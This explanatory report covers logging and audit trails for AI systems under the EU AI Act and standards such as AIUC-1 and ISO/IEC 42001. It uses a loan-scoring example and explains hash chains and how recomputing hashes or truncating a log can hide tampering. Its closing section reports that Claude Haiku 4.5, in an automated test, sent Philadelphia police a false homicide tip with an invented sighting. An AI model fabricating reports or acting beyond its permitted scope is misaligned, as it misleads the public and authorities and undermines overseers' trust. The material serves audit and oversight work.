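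ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, was still a final draft in early December 2026, according to its ISO/IEC catalogue entry. prEN 18229-1 is due on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June. If both dates hold, prEN 18229-1 will appear two weeks before the ISO/IEC 24970 edition that its users need, and only about six months before the Act's duties reach credit scoring.

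The free text of ISO/IEC 24970 comes from the draft that national bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026, and the final draft may differ. It gives a typical log entry five components:

- a timestamp
- a source identifier, showing which component or person produced the entry
- an event code, such as "error", "inference" or "user override"
- the content, such as input features or output values
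- a severity level

An annex contains a fuller information model for this data. The annex is "informative", so companies do not have to follow it. The free sample includes only its heading, but VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the annex as a sample data structure that companies can adapt.

The system logs events triggered by its operation, by automated monitoring or by human oversight. In the loan software, these could be an application, a warning that applicants no longer resemble the training data, and an officer's override. Under the draft, companies are also to consider risk when they decide which events to detect, treat as relevant and record.

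In international standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. In the free text on design, entries "should be timestamped", but VDE lists timestamps among the information that logs must capture under a later clause. Most of the other required information in VDE's summary concerns errors, such as error codes, failed operations and recovery steps. The most harmful loan refusal may cause no software error, so a provider that builds its log around errors could miss it.

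### AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can already certify against AIUC-1, which includes a logging requirement, E015, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, a copy from April 2026. E015 calls on companies to keep logs of the system's processes, actions and outputs "where permitted", to support investigations, audits and explanations of the system's behaviour. It is mandatory for every type of system, with a frequency of every 12 months, but the same copy of the standard makes flagging high-risk outputs for human review optional.

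E015 has two core controls. The first is to log enough activity to investigate an incident, such as inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata. Typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code or its configuration, or example log entries. The second is to store the logs with suitable retention periods, access controls and "data sanitation", such as masking personal details. Typical evidence is screenshots of the storage settings. Protecting the log against later changes is a supplemental control.

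This evidence shows that someone configured logging, but a company can choose its best entries as examples. An auditor gets stronger evidence by submitting an invented loan application, noting the time and result, and asking the company to find the matching entry. The auditor should then repeat the test with an application that causes an error, because the software may crash before it writes to the log.

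ISO/IEC 42001 addresses whether anyone has to switch the log on, which Article 12 leaves open. Under control A.6.2.8, the organisation decides in which phases of the system's life to keep event logs, which must at least cover the period of use, according to Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs*. Cyberday's *AI system recording of event logs* adds that the organisation should document its decision in a policy. The organisation can omit this control, like others in Annex A, if it justifies doing so.

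| Source | What to record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Events relevant to risk, monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring | At least six months |
| prEN 18229-1, public sample | Events chosen through risk analysis | For irreversible harm, until someone can identify it and trace its cause |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | Events chosen by risk, with three kinds of trigger | A retention policy in the technical documentation |
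| AIUC-1 E015 (myctrl.tools) | Inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata, for example | An "appropriate" period |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.8 (Aviso Consultancy) | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | Not specified |

### Logging an agent's tool calls

An AI agent needs a more detailed log because it acts through tool calls. A loan agent might call a credit bureau for the applicant's file, a payroll service to check her salary and an email program to send the decision.

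Suppose the agent refuses an applicant because it read the credit file of someone with the same name. A log that contains only the refusal won't show how this happened. If the log also includes the request to the credit bureau and the bureau's reply, an auditor can see whether the agent requested the wrong person's file or the bureau sent the wrong one, two errors that need different remedies.

E015 covers "actions", with processing steps as an example. For an agent, these would ordinarily include tool calls. Pillar Security's *Insufficient AI and Agent Interaction Logging* links tool-call logging to E015, to ISO/IEC 42001's control and to Articles 12 and 19 of the Act. This is a security vendor's reading, though a natural one. AIUC restricts unsafe tool calls under a separate requirement. An auditor should check the full text of that requirement for further logging duties, since a record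 of blocked calls is an obvious way to show that the restriction works.

Pillar Security gives the example of a log that includes an agent's tool calls but not its reasoning, so investigators cannot reconstruct why the agent used a sensitive tool. Recording the reasoning text would help them, but the log would prove only that the model produced that text, not that the reasoning caused the call.

D004, in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, requires outside experts to test an agent's tool calls at least every three months. An auditor can also use these tests to check the log. If the experts' records show that the agent attempted 200 calls and the log contains 188, then 12 are missing from the log. The 200 should include blocked calls, because an investigator would want to know about an attempt to reach a forbidden account.

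Companies still record tool calls in different ways. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has published proposals for a common format. *Verifiable ACRs* (IETF, 2026) compares the logging requirements of several compliance frameworks and defines a record of conversations with agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and the level of trust. Neither draft is binding, and Sharif's expires in February 2027.

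### One loan record, field by field

The table below sets out a record of one decision by the lender. The software recommended refusal, and the officer approved the loan.

| Field | Entry | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028; scored 10:42:07, decided 11:05:31 | Did the officer decide before the lender's letter went out at 11:00? |
| Case | L-20418 | Which applicant does the record concern? |
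| Model version | 3.2.1 | Was this the version that the provider had assessed? |
| Input reference | Saved copy 88F1 of the application and credit file | Did the software score the right person's data? |
| Output | Default risk of 27% | Was the case close to the limit or far above it? |
| Threshold | Refuse above 25% | Did the software recommend refusal? |
| Overseer's action | Officer 17 approved the loan | Did a person depart from the recommendation, and who was it? |
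| Reason | "Payments missed during hospital stay; salary has resumed" | What grounds did the officer give? |

In practice this would be at least two log entries, one for the score and one for the decision, linked by the case number. Without the case number, the lender could still calculate its average score or count its refusals, but it could not answer an applicant's complaint.

The times show that the officer decided 23 minutes after the software produced its score. By then a refusal letter had gone out, so the lender had to reverse the refusal. Without the times, the officer would appear to have overridden the refusal before it reached the applicant.

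An auditor can sometimes work out a missing field from the others. If the model version is missing, the lender's update history may show which version was running at 10:42. This fails if the lender was updating its servers one by one that morning and both the old and new versions were in use. If the output is missing, the auditor can run version 3.2.1 again on the saved data. But some models give different answers to the same input, and even a result of 27% would not prove that the officer saw that figure on her screen.

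The input reference must lead to a copy of the data as it was at 10:42, because a link to the applicant's current credit file would include whatever the bureau has added since. Saving copies is the expensive part of the log. If the lender handles 2,000 applications a day and each record takes 500 bytes, six months of records take up about 183 megabytes. Saved applications and credit files, at two megabytes per application, would take up 732 gigabytes. A lender that wants to save money will be tempted to drop the copies first, but without them nobody could repeat the software's assessment.

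Lenders can easily overlook the threshold because it is often a business setting outside the model. Suppose the lender lowered it from 30% to 25% on 13 March. With the same model, the software would have recommended approving an applicant with a 27% risk on 12 March and refusing them on 14 March. If the log omits the threshold, the auditor cannot tell whether officer 17 overrode the software or agreed with it, and the lender's override rate is unreliable.

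If the officer's action is missing from the audit trail, the lender's accounts will still show that it paid out the loan. An officer could have overridden the recommendation, or a software fault could have caused the payment despite it.

Recording the reason lets an auditor compare cases. If officer 17 accepted a hospital stay as grounds for approval here but refused another applicant in the same position, the lender has to explain the difference. The field proves only what the officer wrote, and she may have written it after the complaint arrived, so the entry needs its own timestamp. A menu that offers "other" as a reason will produce completed fields that contain almost no information.

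The public wording of these standards does not list the threshold or the overseer's reason among the items to record, although general terms such as "metadata" and "annotations" could include them. A lender that logs only the items in E015's examples would have the time, input, output and officer's action. It could show that officer 17 approved a loan with a 27% risk of default, but not that she had overridden a refusal or why.

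## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

A loan record with every field filled in is useful as evidence only if outsiders have reason to believe it. The lender's staff run the database, and some of them may gain from changing the record. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, judges a log by whether an outsider can trust it without trusting the company that kept it.

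### Four properties of a reliable log

A log can be wrong in four ways. In the loan record described earlier, the software estimated an applicant's default risk at 27%, a refusal letter went out at 11:00, and officer 17 approved the loan at 11:05.

- Completeness means that the log contains every event it should. Suppose the software refuses another applicant and crashes before it writes the entry. The other entries are accurate, in order and linked to the right people, but that refusal is missing.
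- Integrity means that nobody has changed an entry since the system wrote it. If the borrower stops paying, a manager might change the risk from 27% to 22%, which is below the limit for refusal. The officer then appears to have followed the software. Every event is still there, in order and under the right name.
- Order means that the log shows events in the sequence in which they happened. If the clock on the officer's computer runs ten minutes slow, the log puts her approval at 10:55, before the letter. Nobody has removed or altered anything, and the log identifies the right officer.
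- Attribution means that the log identifies the person, model or agent that acted. If officer 17 lends a colleague her password, his decisions appear under her number, although the log is complete, unaltered and in order.

Companies often conflate a log's being complete with its being unaltered. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six common claims, and considers it impossible to establish from records that a log is tamper-proof. A company can show at most that its log is tamper-evident, meaning that others can detect later changes, and it needs separate evidence to show that the log is complete.

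### Write-once storage and separate access

The simplest protection is to restrict what people can do to the log. With append-only storage, users can add entries but not change or delete them, though an administrator may still be able to turn that restriction off. Write-once storage, also called WORM ("write once, read many"), blocks changes and deletions for a fixed period. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends the "Compliance mode" of its S3 storage service for logs that a company must keep unaltered. In that mode, even the customer's most powerful account cannot delete a locked file early.

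Write-once storage protects a log entry only after the entry has been copied there. If the lender copies its log every midnight, the manager can change 27% to 22% before midnight, and the storage will preserve the false figure.

The people whose work appears in the log should not be able to edit it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two controls in NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53. AC-5 requires separation of duties, and AU-9 protects audit information against unauthorised changes and deletion. Swiss rules quoted by the country's data protection authority, EDÖB, require companies to keep certain logs apart from the system that processes the personal data. Only the people who check compliance or security may access these logs, and only for that purpose.

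An auditor can test the separation by submitting a fake loan application and asking a loan officer, the head of lending and a database administrator to each try to delete its log entry. The administrator is the most likely to succeed. Even if all three fail, the company as a whole still controls the log. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), an append-only log within the same "trust domain" does not remove the need to trust the operator.

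### A hash chain of three entries

A hash chain makes changes to records detectable, even when someone has the power to make them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. The same record always gives the same hash. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash.

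The software computes each entry's hash from the previous hash and the new record:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the i-th record, h(i) is its hash and H is the hash function. Because h(i−1) depends on every earlier record, h(i) does too. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' actions against signed instructions, uses essentially this formula.

In a toy example, each hash is the last two digits of 7 × (previous hash) + (record), with a starting value of 11. The records are three default risks: 18, 27 and 31.

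- h(1): 7 × 11 + 18 = 95, so the hash is 95.
- h(2): 7 × 95 + 27 = 692, so the hash is 92.
- h(3): 7 × 92 + 31 = 675, so the hash is 75.

Now the manager changes the second record from 27 to 22. An auditor recomputes the chain from the start and compares the results with the stored hashes.

| What the manager changes | Stored hashes | Recomputed hashes | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95, 92, 75 | 95, 92, 75 | None |
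| Record 2 | 95, 92, 75 | 95, 87, 40 | From entry 2 |
| Record 2 and its hash | 95, 87, 75 | 95, 87, 40 | At entry 3 |
| Record 2 and both later hashes | 95, 87, 40 | 95, 87, 40 | None |

To hide one change, the manager has to recompute every later hash, which takes a computer very little time even for a long log. The chain then looks intact, and only someone who kept a copy of the original final hash, 75, can tell that it has changed to 40.

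The chain also protects the order of the entries. If the manager swaps the second and third records and recomputes the hashes, the final hash becomes 99. But the chain protects the order in which the software wrote the entries, which may differ from the order of events. It would also preserve the wrong time from the officer's slow clock.

The toy function is too weak for real use, since a record of 127 has the same hash as 27. With SHA-256, a forger could not in practice find a different record with the same hash.

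### What a hash chain cannot reveal

A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never recorded. If the software crashes before it records a refusal, the next entry links to the last one recorded, so the chain is still valid and its final hash matches the outside copy. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a prototype that chains an AI agent's actions. It detected every edit, deletion and reordering they tried, as well as every "fork", in which someone shows different histories to different people, and it raised no false alarms. They explicitly exclude completeness from the system's goals because it can protect only the events that reach it.

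Evidence of completeness has to come from a record that the agent does not write, such as a mail server's list of delivered messages. Zhao presents a proof, under a formal model, that a claim about every action cannot be supported without such a record. An incomplete log can still disprove a claim. If the lender says that an officer reviewed every refusal in March, one authenticated refusal without a review contradicts it. However, if part of the review log is missing, the lack of an entry does not prove that nobody did the review. In that case Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor has to identify the missing record.

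Sequence numbers help auditors detect deleted entries. In Keyfactor's *Integrity Protected Security Audit Log*, each computer that writes to the log numbers its own entries from zero. If 56 is followed by 58, someone has removed entry 57. This check can't detect an event that never received a number, because it leaves no gap.

A chain also doesn't show whether someone has deleted entries from the end. If the manager deletes the third entry, the remaining hashes are 95 and 92, which form a valid chain of two. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a safety screen for AI-designed genetic sequences, notes that a verifier can't tell a truncated log from one that was always that short without a final hash and an entry count from another source. Sharif proposes that an agent end each session with a closing record that includes the number of entries. If someone deletes the closing record too, the session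 looks as if the agent crashed, so monitoring software should flag every session without one.

A company can defend against both truncation and a full rewrite by regularly sending the latest hash somewhere outside its control, such as to an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. The copy proves that the log existed in a certain form by a certain time, but not that its entries were true. Someone who takes over the recording software can still add false entries that chain correctly.

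The more often the company sends the hash, the fewer records it could change unnoticed. A lender that scores 2,000 applications a day and sends the hash daily could alter up to 2,000 scores before sending the next one. If it sends the hash hourly and applications arrive evenly around the clock, that number falls to about 83.

Storing hashes externally need not cost much. Bindschaedler and colleagues published a hash for every 100 events on a low-cost blockchain, at $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. A lender with an appointed auditor can email the hash to the auditor instead, provided the auditor keeps it where the lender cannot access it.

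### Proving who or what acted

An entry's author can sign it digitally with a private key to prove where it came from, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In a demonstration by AERF (2026), a project that publishes a format for signed receipts of agents' actions, changing one digit of an insurance claim's number, from CLM-9920 to CLM-9921, makes the signature check fail.

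A valid signature shows which key signed the record, but not who used the key. AERF acknowledges that its format does not stop a key holder from signing a false statement. For example, an agent can sign a report of a credit check it never made. Signatures by people are still vulnerable to password sharing. If signing also requires a personal security device, officer 17 would have to hand over both the password and the device for someone else to sign as officer 17.

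The identity of an AI agent can be more or less trustworthy. Sharif defines five levels:

- L0: the agent has no cryptographic identity.
- L1: the agent has a key, but nobody else vouches for it.
- L2: an authority has issued the agent's identity.
- L3: the agent and the other party have verified each other.
- L4: as L3, with continuous monitoring and checks that the identity has not been revoked.

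At L0 and L1 the agent may write its own records. An agent that records its own actions could leave some out, so from L2 upwards a separate component should write them, such as a gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through. A gateway makes the record more complete and improves attribution, but only for traffic that passes through it.

An auditor also needs to know whether an agent's identity was valid when the agent acted. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) proposes an append-only log of when agents' identities are created, changed and revoked. If the lender revoked its loan agent's identity on 13 March, a decision signed with it on 14 March needs investigating.

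A record can identify which agent acted without showing whether anyone had authorised the action. In a hypothetical case Zhao wrote for teaching, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user's confirmation in its chat window. The company's policy requires permission from a separate authorisation server, which holds none for this email. The agent's log shows a confirmation under the user's account, but not that the user gave the required permission or understood what the agent was about to send. An IETF draft also treats such confirmations as insufficient by themselves.

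Delegation makes attribution harder. If the lender's agent asks a second agent to fetch a credit file, the bureau's log may list only the second agent. According to the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft, existing audit records do not consistently show who delegated what. Bindschaedler and colleagues address this by having the second agent record who made the request, the hash of the matching entry in the first agent's log, and the limits of the authority it received. An auditor can then follow the request from one company to the other.

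### An audit trail for a model's whole life

Most of these proposals call for a record of what a system did. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also calls for a record of how the system came to be in use. In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version of the model was live, which instructions and settings it had, and who approved them. In many companies that information is scattered across emails, configuration files and developers' tools.

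Their architecture has three layers:

1. The capture layer collects events from the software used to train, deploy and monitor a model. It also collects human decisions, including approvals, attestations and "risk waivers", which allow exceptions to normal controls.
2. The store layer keeps the events in an append-only log, linked by a hash chain. A company can add signatures or outside timestamps.
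3. The use layer lets auditors check the chain, reconstruct a timeline for one model and compare versions.

llm-audit-trail is a small open-source Python library built to show that this is feasible. Developers attach it to a training script or web server, and managers enter approvals through a command-line tool. The library records everything in one text file with SHA-256 hashes. A checking function replays the hash chain and reports how many entries it checked and where the first mismatch occurs.

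Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as "modest" but report no measurements of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured theirs, mostly on artificial workloads. Their full system added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. If the lender writes two entries for each of its 2,000 daily applications, this adds about 0.2 seconds and 2 megabytes a day. Overhead is therefore a weak excuse for leaving out a hash chain at this scale. A very busy system might behave differently, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* rightly asks whether a log stays complete under real load, since an overloaded recorder may drop entries.

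The Ojewale team also overstate what a replay can prove when they write that it confirms nobody has altered or truncated the trail. Someone who deletes the last fifty lines of the file leaves a valid, shorter chain, and someone who controls the file can recompute the whole chain. An auditor could detect such changes by comparing the file with the team's optional outside timestamps, if the company uses them.

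### What the standards require

Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording but does not mention tamper evidence. AIUC-1 covers tamper evidence in E015.3, which is listed as a supplemental control in the April 2026 copy. Under the control's wording in myctrl.tools, a company may make its logs "tamper-evident and independently verifiable". The examples include preventing changes and deletions, and making gaps, omissions and reordering detectable.

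E015.3 covers order and part of completeness as well as integrity. The typical evidence is weaker than its wording. That evidence can be a screenshot of write-once storage, hashing or append-only settings, none of which shows that an omission is detectable. A screenshot of a hash chain also doesn't show that anyone outside the company holds a copy of the latest hash. An auditor should change one entry in a copy of the log, delete the last ten entries from another copy, and see whether the company's checks detect both changes.

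Since the control is supplemental, a company could be certified even if its administrators can freely edit the log. The numbering has also changed. AERF's May 2026 comparison lists log integrity as E015.4 and includes a separate control, E015.2, on recording agents' origins, delegation and authorisation. In the April copy, E015.2 refers to storage, so a buyer who sees that number in an audit report needs to know which version of the standard was used.

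HITRUST's draft requirement details what the record must contain, including the exact input and output, the user account and the model version. For protecting the record, it refers to the organisation's own policy, so a weak policy makes the test easier to pass.

The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, has a clause called "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". The clause is probably short, since five other headings start on the same page, according to the table of contents published by iTeh Standards. The international draft ISO/IEC 24970 also covers protecting logged data and balancing detail against privacy, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*.

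Companies should be careful with third-party claims that a log format meets these drafts. Sharif maps his proposal to both, but describes prEN 18229-1 as a transparency standard and ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes, when both are about logging.

### Full records and data protection

A more detailed log is more useful to an auditor but also holds more personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to limit personal data to what they need and gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) points out that logging counts as processing under the GDPR. In 2022 Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation whose logs held too much information about people's erasure requests.

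The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. A refused applicant therefore cannot normally make the lender delete a log entry that the AI Act still requires. The right to erasure conflicts more with record-keeping when the lender logs more detail than the law requires or keeps logs for longer.

Redaction removes or masks personal details, ideally before the software writes the log entry. It can also remove evidence. If a loan agent reads the credit file of someone with the same name as the applicant, masking the birth dates could keep an auditor from seeing the mistake.

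Another solution is to put a reference and a hash in the log and keep the content in a separate store. The lender can then delete a credit file without breaking the chain. But as *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) explains, once the file is gone, the hash can show only whether two inputs were the same, not what they were.

Hashes of short, predictable data also offer little privacy. A century contains only about 36,500 birth dates, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second and look for a match. Sharif's statement that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original therefore holds for a long document but not for a birth date. Adding a long random secret to each date before hashing prevents this search, as long as the secret stays out of the log.

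Encrypting log events with separate keys lets a company disclose only some of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The software derives these keys from a single batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for example through a court order, can read every event in the batch.

Deleting a key can also serve as erasure, because nobody can then read the data. This works if the lender gives each applicant an independent key and deletes every copy, including backups. If the keys were instead derived from a batch key, the lender could derive the deleted key again.

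Timed deletion removes old content automatically, but the company has to design the log for it. If personal data is in write-once storage with a five-year lock, the lender cannot erase it after one year. If the hash chain covers the content directly, deleting an entry breaks the link to the next. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the old hash. But an auditor can no longer recompute that hash, so someone could change the tombstone's date without being noticed.

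*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, avoids this problem. Its chain covers a digest (a hash) of the content together with the decision, while the encrypted content is stored outside the chain. After the retention period, the software clears the content and adds an entry recording that it did so. The auditor can still verify the chain and see that a decision took place and what the outcome was, but nobody can re-examine the decision itself.

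Staff have privacy interests too. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit logs to justify surveillance of workers. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) notes that signatures can expose people to coercion, and allows them to sign under pseudonyms. "Officer 17" is such a pseudonym if the list linking numbers to names is stored elsewhere. The lender has to keep that list for as long as the log, because without it nobody can tell who approved the loan.

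## What accountability needs besides a record

Even if a lender's log is complete, unaltered and identifies everyone who worked on an application, nobody may have to explain a refusal to the applicant. *Accountability*, a page in Open Cybersecurity's unofficial guide to AIUC-1, states that "Accountability in AI is traceability". Scholars of public administration usually mean something more demanding by the word.

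### A duty to answer to someone

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a regulator, a board of directors or a professional body.

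A financial supervisor is a forum for the lender because it can demand the file, decide whether the refusal was lawful and impose a fine. The applicant can ask questions too, but the lender can ignore her unless she can take the matter to someone with power over the lender. If the lender published its logs voluntarily, it would be transparent, but it would not be accountable until someone could make it answer for them. Consequences only have to be possible, so a supervisor who investigates the lender and clears it has still held it to account.

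An AI model cannot be the party held to account. It can generate an explanation of a refusal, but a supervisor cannot fine it or bar it from the industry. If an audit trail ends at "model 3.2.1", an investigator still has to find the person or company that answers for the model.

### From a full log to an accountable person

Take again the lender that lowers its software's limit for refusal from a 30% default risk to 25%. The next day a loan officer follows the software's recommendation and refuses an applicant with a risk of 27%. The log contains all of this. It does not follow that someone is accountable for the refusal, because that conclusion needs five more premises:

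1. Someone is named. The log identifies the officer, but perhaps not whoever chose 25%. The risk department may have proposed the figure, a committee approved it and an engineer entered it, and each can point to the others. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands.
2. That person had authority. The lender may list its compliance officer as the software's owner although only the head of lending can change the limit. She could explain the refusal, but she could not have prevented it.
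3. That person could have known. If the software's provider changed the model without telling the lender, the head of lending may have had no way to discover that it now scored part-time workers as riskier. He has a weaker excuse if the monthly refusal figures showed the change and he never opened them.
4. That person must answer. An internal policy that makes the head of lending responsible for the limit may oblige him to explain it to the board, but not to the applicant or a regulator.
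5. Someone reads the record. If nobody examines the refusals and the applicant does not complain, no one will ask the head of lending anything.

A good log helps accountability most by showing who acted and what information they had. It cannot give anyone authority or create a duty to answer. Accountability is also possible without a log. A court can hold a lender liable for a loan refusal the lender cannot explain, and the missing records may count against the lender. But a log lets the court check the lender's explanation.

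### What the standards add

AIUC-1 supplies some of these premises for AI agents. Requirements E001 to E003 call for documented plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), with procedures for notifying people. E004 covers system changes and, according to Open Cybersecurity's summary, calls for a change-approval policy, a RACI chart and code signing for production software.

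A RACI chart lists who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, who is consulted and who is informed. If a bank wants its agent to waive fees of up to €500, a developer might be responsible for the change and the head of customer service accountable for it. The developer consults the legal department and informs the call centre. Code signing then attaches a digital signature to the approved version, so that the bank's servers can reject any other version, but only if someone has set them to check signatures.

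"Accountable" has a narrower meaning in a RACI chart than in Bovens's definition. The chart shows who signs off the change, but not who can question that person about it afterwards. The failure plans come closer to creating a forum, because they specify whom the company has to tell when something goes wrong. But if the company has to tell only the bank's management and its insurer, a misled customer has nobody to turn to.

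The European quality-management standard, EN 18286, goes into more detail about authority. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October 2026, which gives it a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act. As Smith notes, Article 17 includes an accountability framework that defines the responsibilities of management and staff. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), shows how the standard's drafters approached this, though the final wording may differ. It includes these requirements:

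- The provider defines responsibilities and decision-making authority for every AI system that the quality-management system covers.
- Top management gives a specific role the accountability for overseeing risk management and approving risk controls.
- The provider may outsource tasks, but remains responsible for making sure that the outsourced work complies.
- The provider writes its quality-management documents for auditors and keeps them available to the authorities.

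The last of these matters most for accountability in Bovens's sense, because it prepares the provider to answer to someone outside the company. The draft assigns accountability to a role rather than a named individual, which makes sense because people change jobs. An auditor should therefore ask who held the role on the date of the decision being examined.

EN 18286 applies to providers. In the example above, the lender bought its software and chose the 25% limit itself, so the standard would not govern that choice. ISO/IEC 42001 could govern it, because it covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop or supply it. Its clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities, including responsibility for reporting to top management on how the AI management system performs. Annex A adds controls on AI roles (A.3.2), on plans for communicating incidents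 to users (A.8.4) and on dividing responsibilities among partners, suppliers and customers (A.10.2).

According to Smith, a European standard written for the Act may not let providers choose among controls as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully align with the Act. A.8.4 also has a narrow audience. The loan software's user is the loan officer, so a plan that covers only users would leave out the applicant.

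### Evidence of responsibility

A name in a policy is weak evidence of accountability, since the company can list someone without telling her. The auditor should ask the named owner what she is responsible for, what she can stop and when she last stopped something. If she first learns of her role during the interview, the company has no working control.

A signed approval is stronger evidence if it predates the release and applies to the version that went live. The auditor should start from the software's release history and look for an approval for each change. The approval should also show what information the approver had, because a manager who approved a "minor prompt update" may not have known that it let the agent waive fees.

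The summary of E001 to E003 mentions documented plans, but not rehearsals. A rehearsal can reveal problems that a reader of the plan would miss, such as a contact who has left or a duty phone that nobody answers on Sundays. Good evidence includes the time of each call, the people the team failed to reach and the corrections it made afterwards, and a report that lists no problems deserves some suspicion.

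| Premise | Where the standards address it | Evidence | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is named | AIUC-1 E004; EN 18286 draft; ISO/IEC 42001, clause 5.3 | List of roles with current and past holders | Interview the owner |
| They had authority | EN 18286 draft | Signed approvals; account permissions | Ask the owner to block a trial release |
| They could have known | EN 18286 draft, on competence | Training records; reports sent to the owner | Trace when an earlier problem reached her |
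| They must answer | AIUC-1 E001 to E003; EN 18286 draft, on serious incidents; ISO/IEC 42001, A.8.4 | Incident plan with recipients and deadlines | Hold an unannounced exercise |
| Someone reads the record | EN 18286 draft, on monitoring after sale | Review schedule and findings | Plant a harmless anomaly and time the response |

### The moral crumple zone

The person named in a record may have had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. The nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

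One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut, and much of the blame fell on them, although the designers had chosen what the light would indicate.

Logging overseers' actions can make such blame more likely. For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) of the AI Act requires the system to be able to record who verified a match. It does not require a record of the manager who set the matching threshold or decided how many alerts each guard would handle. If two stadium guards confirm a false match, an investigator who starts with the log will find their names first and may look no further. A loan officer with 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about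 two minutes for each, but the log lists the decisions under her number without identifying the person who set her workload.

But good records can also clear an overseer. Suppose the officer reported in February that the software confused applicants with the same name, and her manager closed the report without acting. In April she refuses the wrong person. If the trail includes her warning, the manager's response, her workload and the data on her screen, it supports her account. Without those records, the manager could deny that she had complained, and she might be unable to prove that she had.

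This defence works only if the log covers her working conditions as well as her actions. Her employer usually decides what to log, and she needs access to the records before the employer deletes them. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would help because it also includes managers' approvals and the exceptions they grant. If a company logs only its overseers' actions, Elish's concern is well founded. An auditor can check this by picking a past incident and seeing whether the trail identifies the people who chose the threshold, the staffing and the deadline.

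The premises on authority and knowledge help to distinguish overseers who deserve blame from scapegoats. A reviewer who had the time, training and power to stop a bad decision but approved it without reading it should answer for that, while one who had only two minutes and no way to stop the decision may have done the best anyone could.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model was in an automated test in which it invented and carried out tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which had a form for tips about the case. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the site gave no description of the perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according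 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic had instructed Claude not to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal details or make destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. This omission is a flaw in the control's design, and under a requirement like E004 an auditor would ask who had approved the instructions.

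Three records of the tip existed, in two organisations.

| Record | Held by | When someone found it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the test | Anthropic | 28 September |
| Entry in the website's tip records | Police | After Anthropic told them in October |
| Notification email | Police | After Anthropic told them in October, still marked as spam |

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in their records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it for investigation. This gave outsiders a useful check on Anthropic's account, because Anthropic did not control those records.

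The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) dates Anthropic's notification to the police to 7 October and a meeting between them to the following day. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) also gives 7 October, but according to a note in Anthropic's report, quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company shared the finding on 8 October. If the earlier date is right, Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip was sent. It took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, so almost 90% of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

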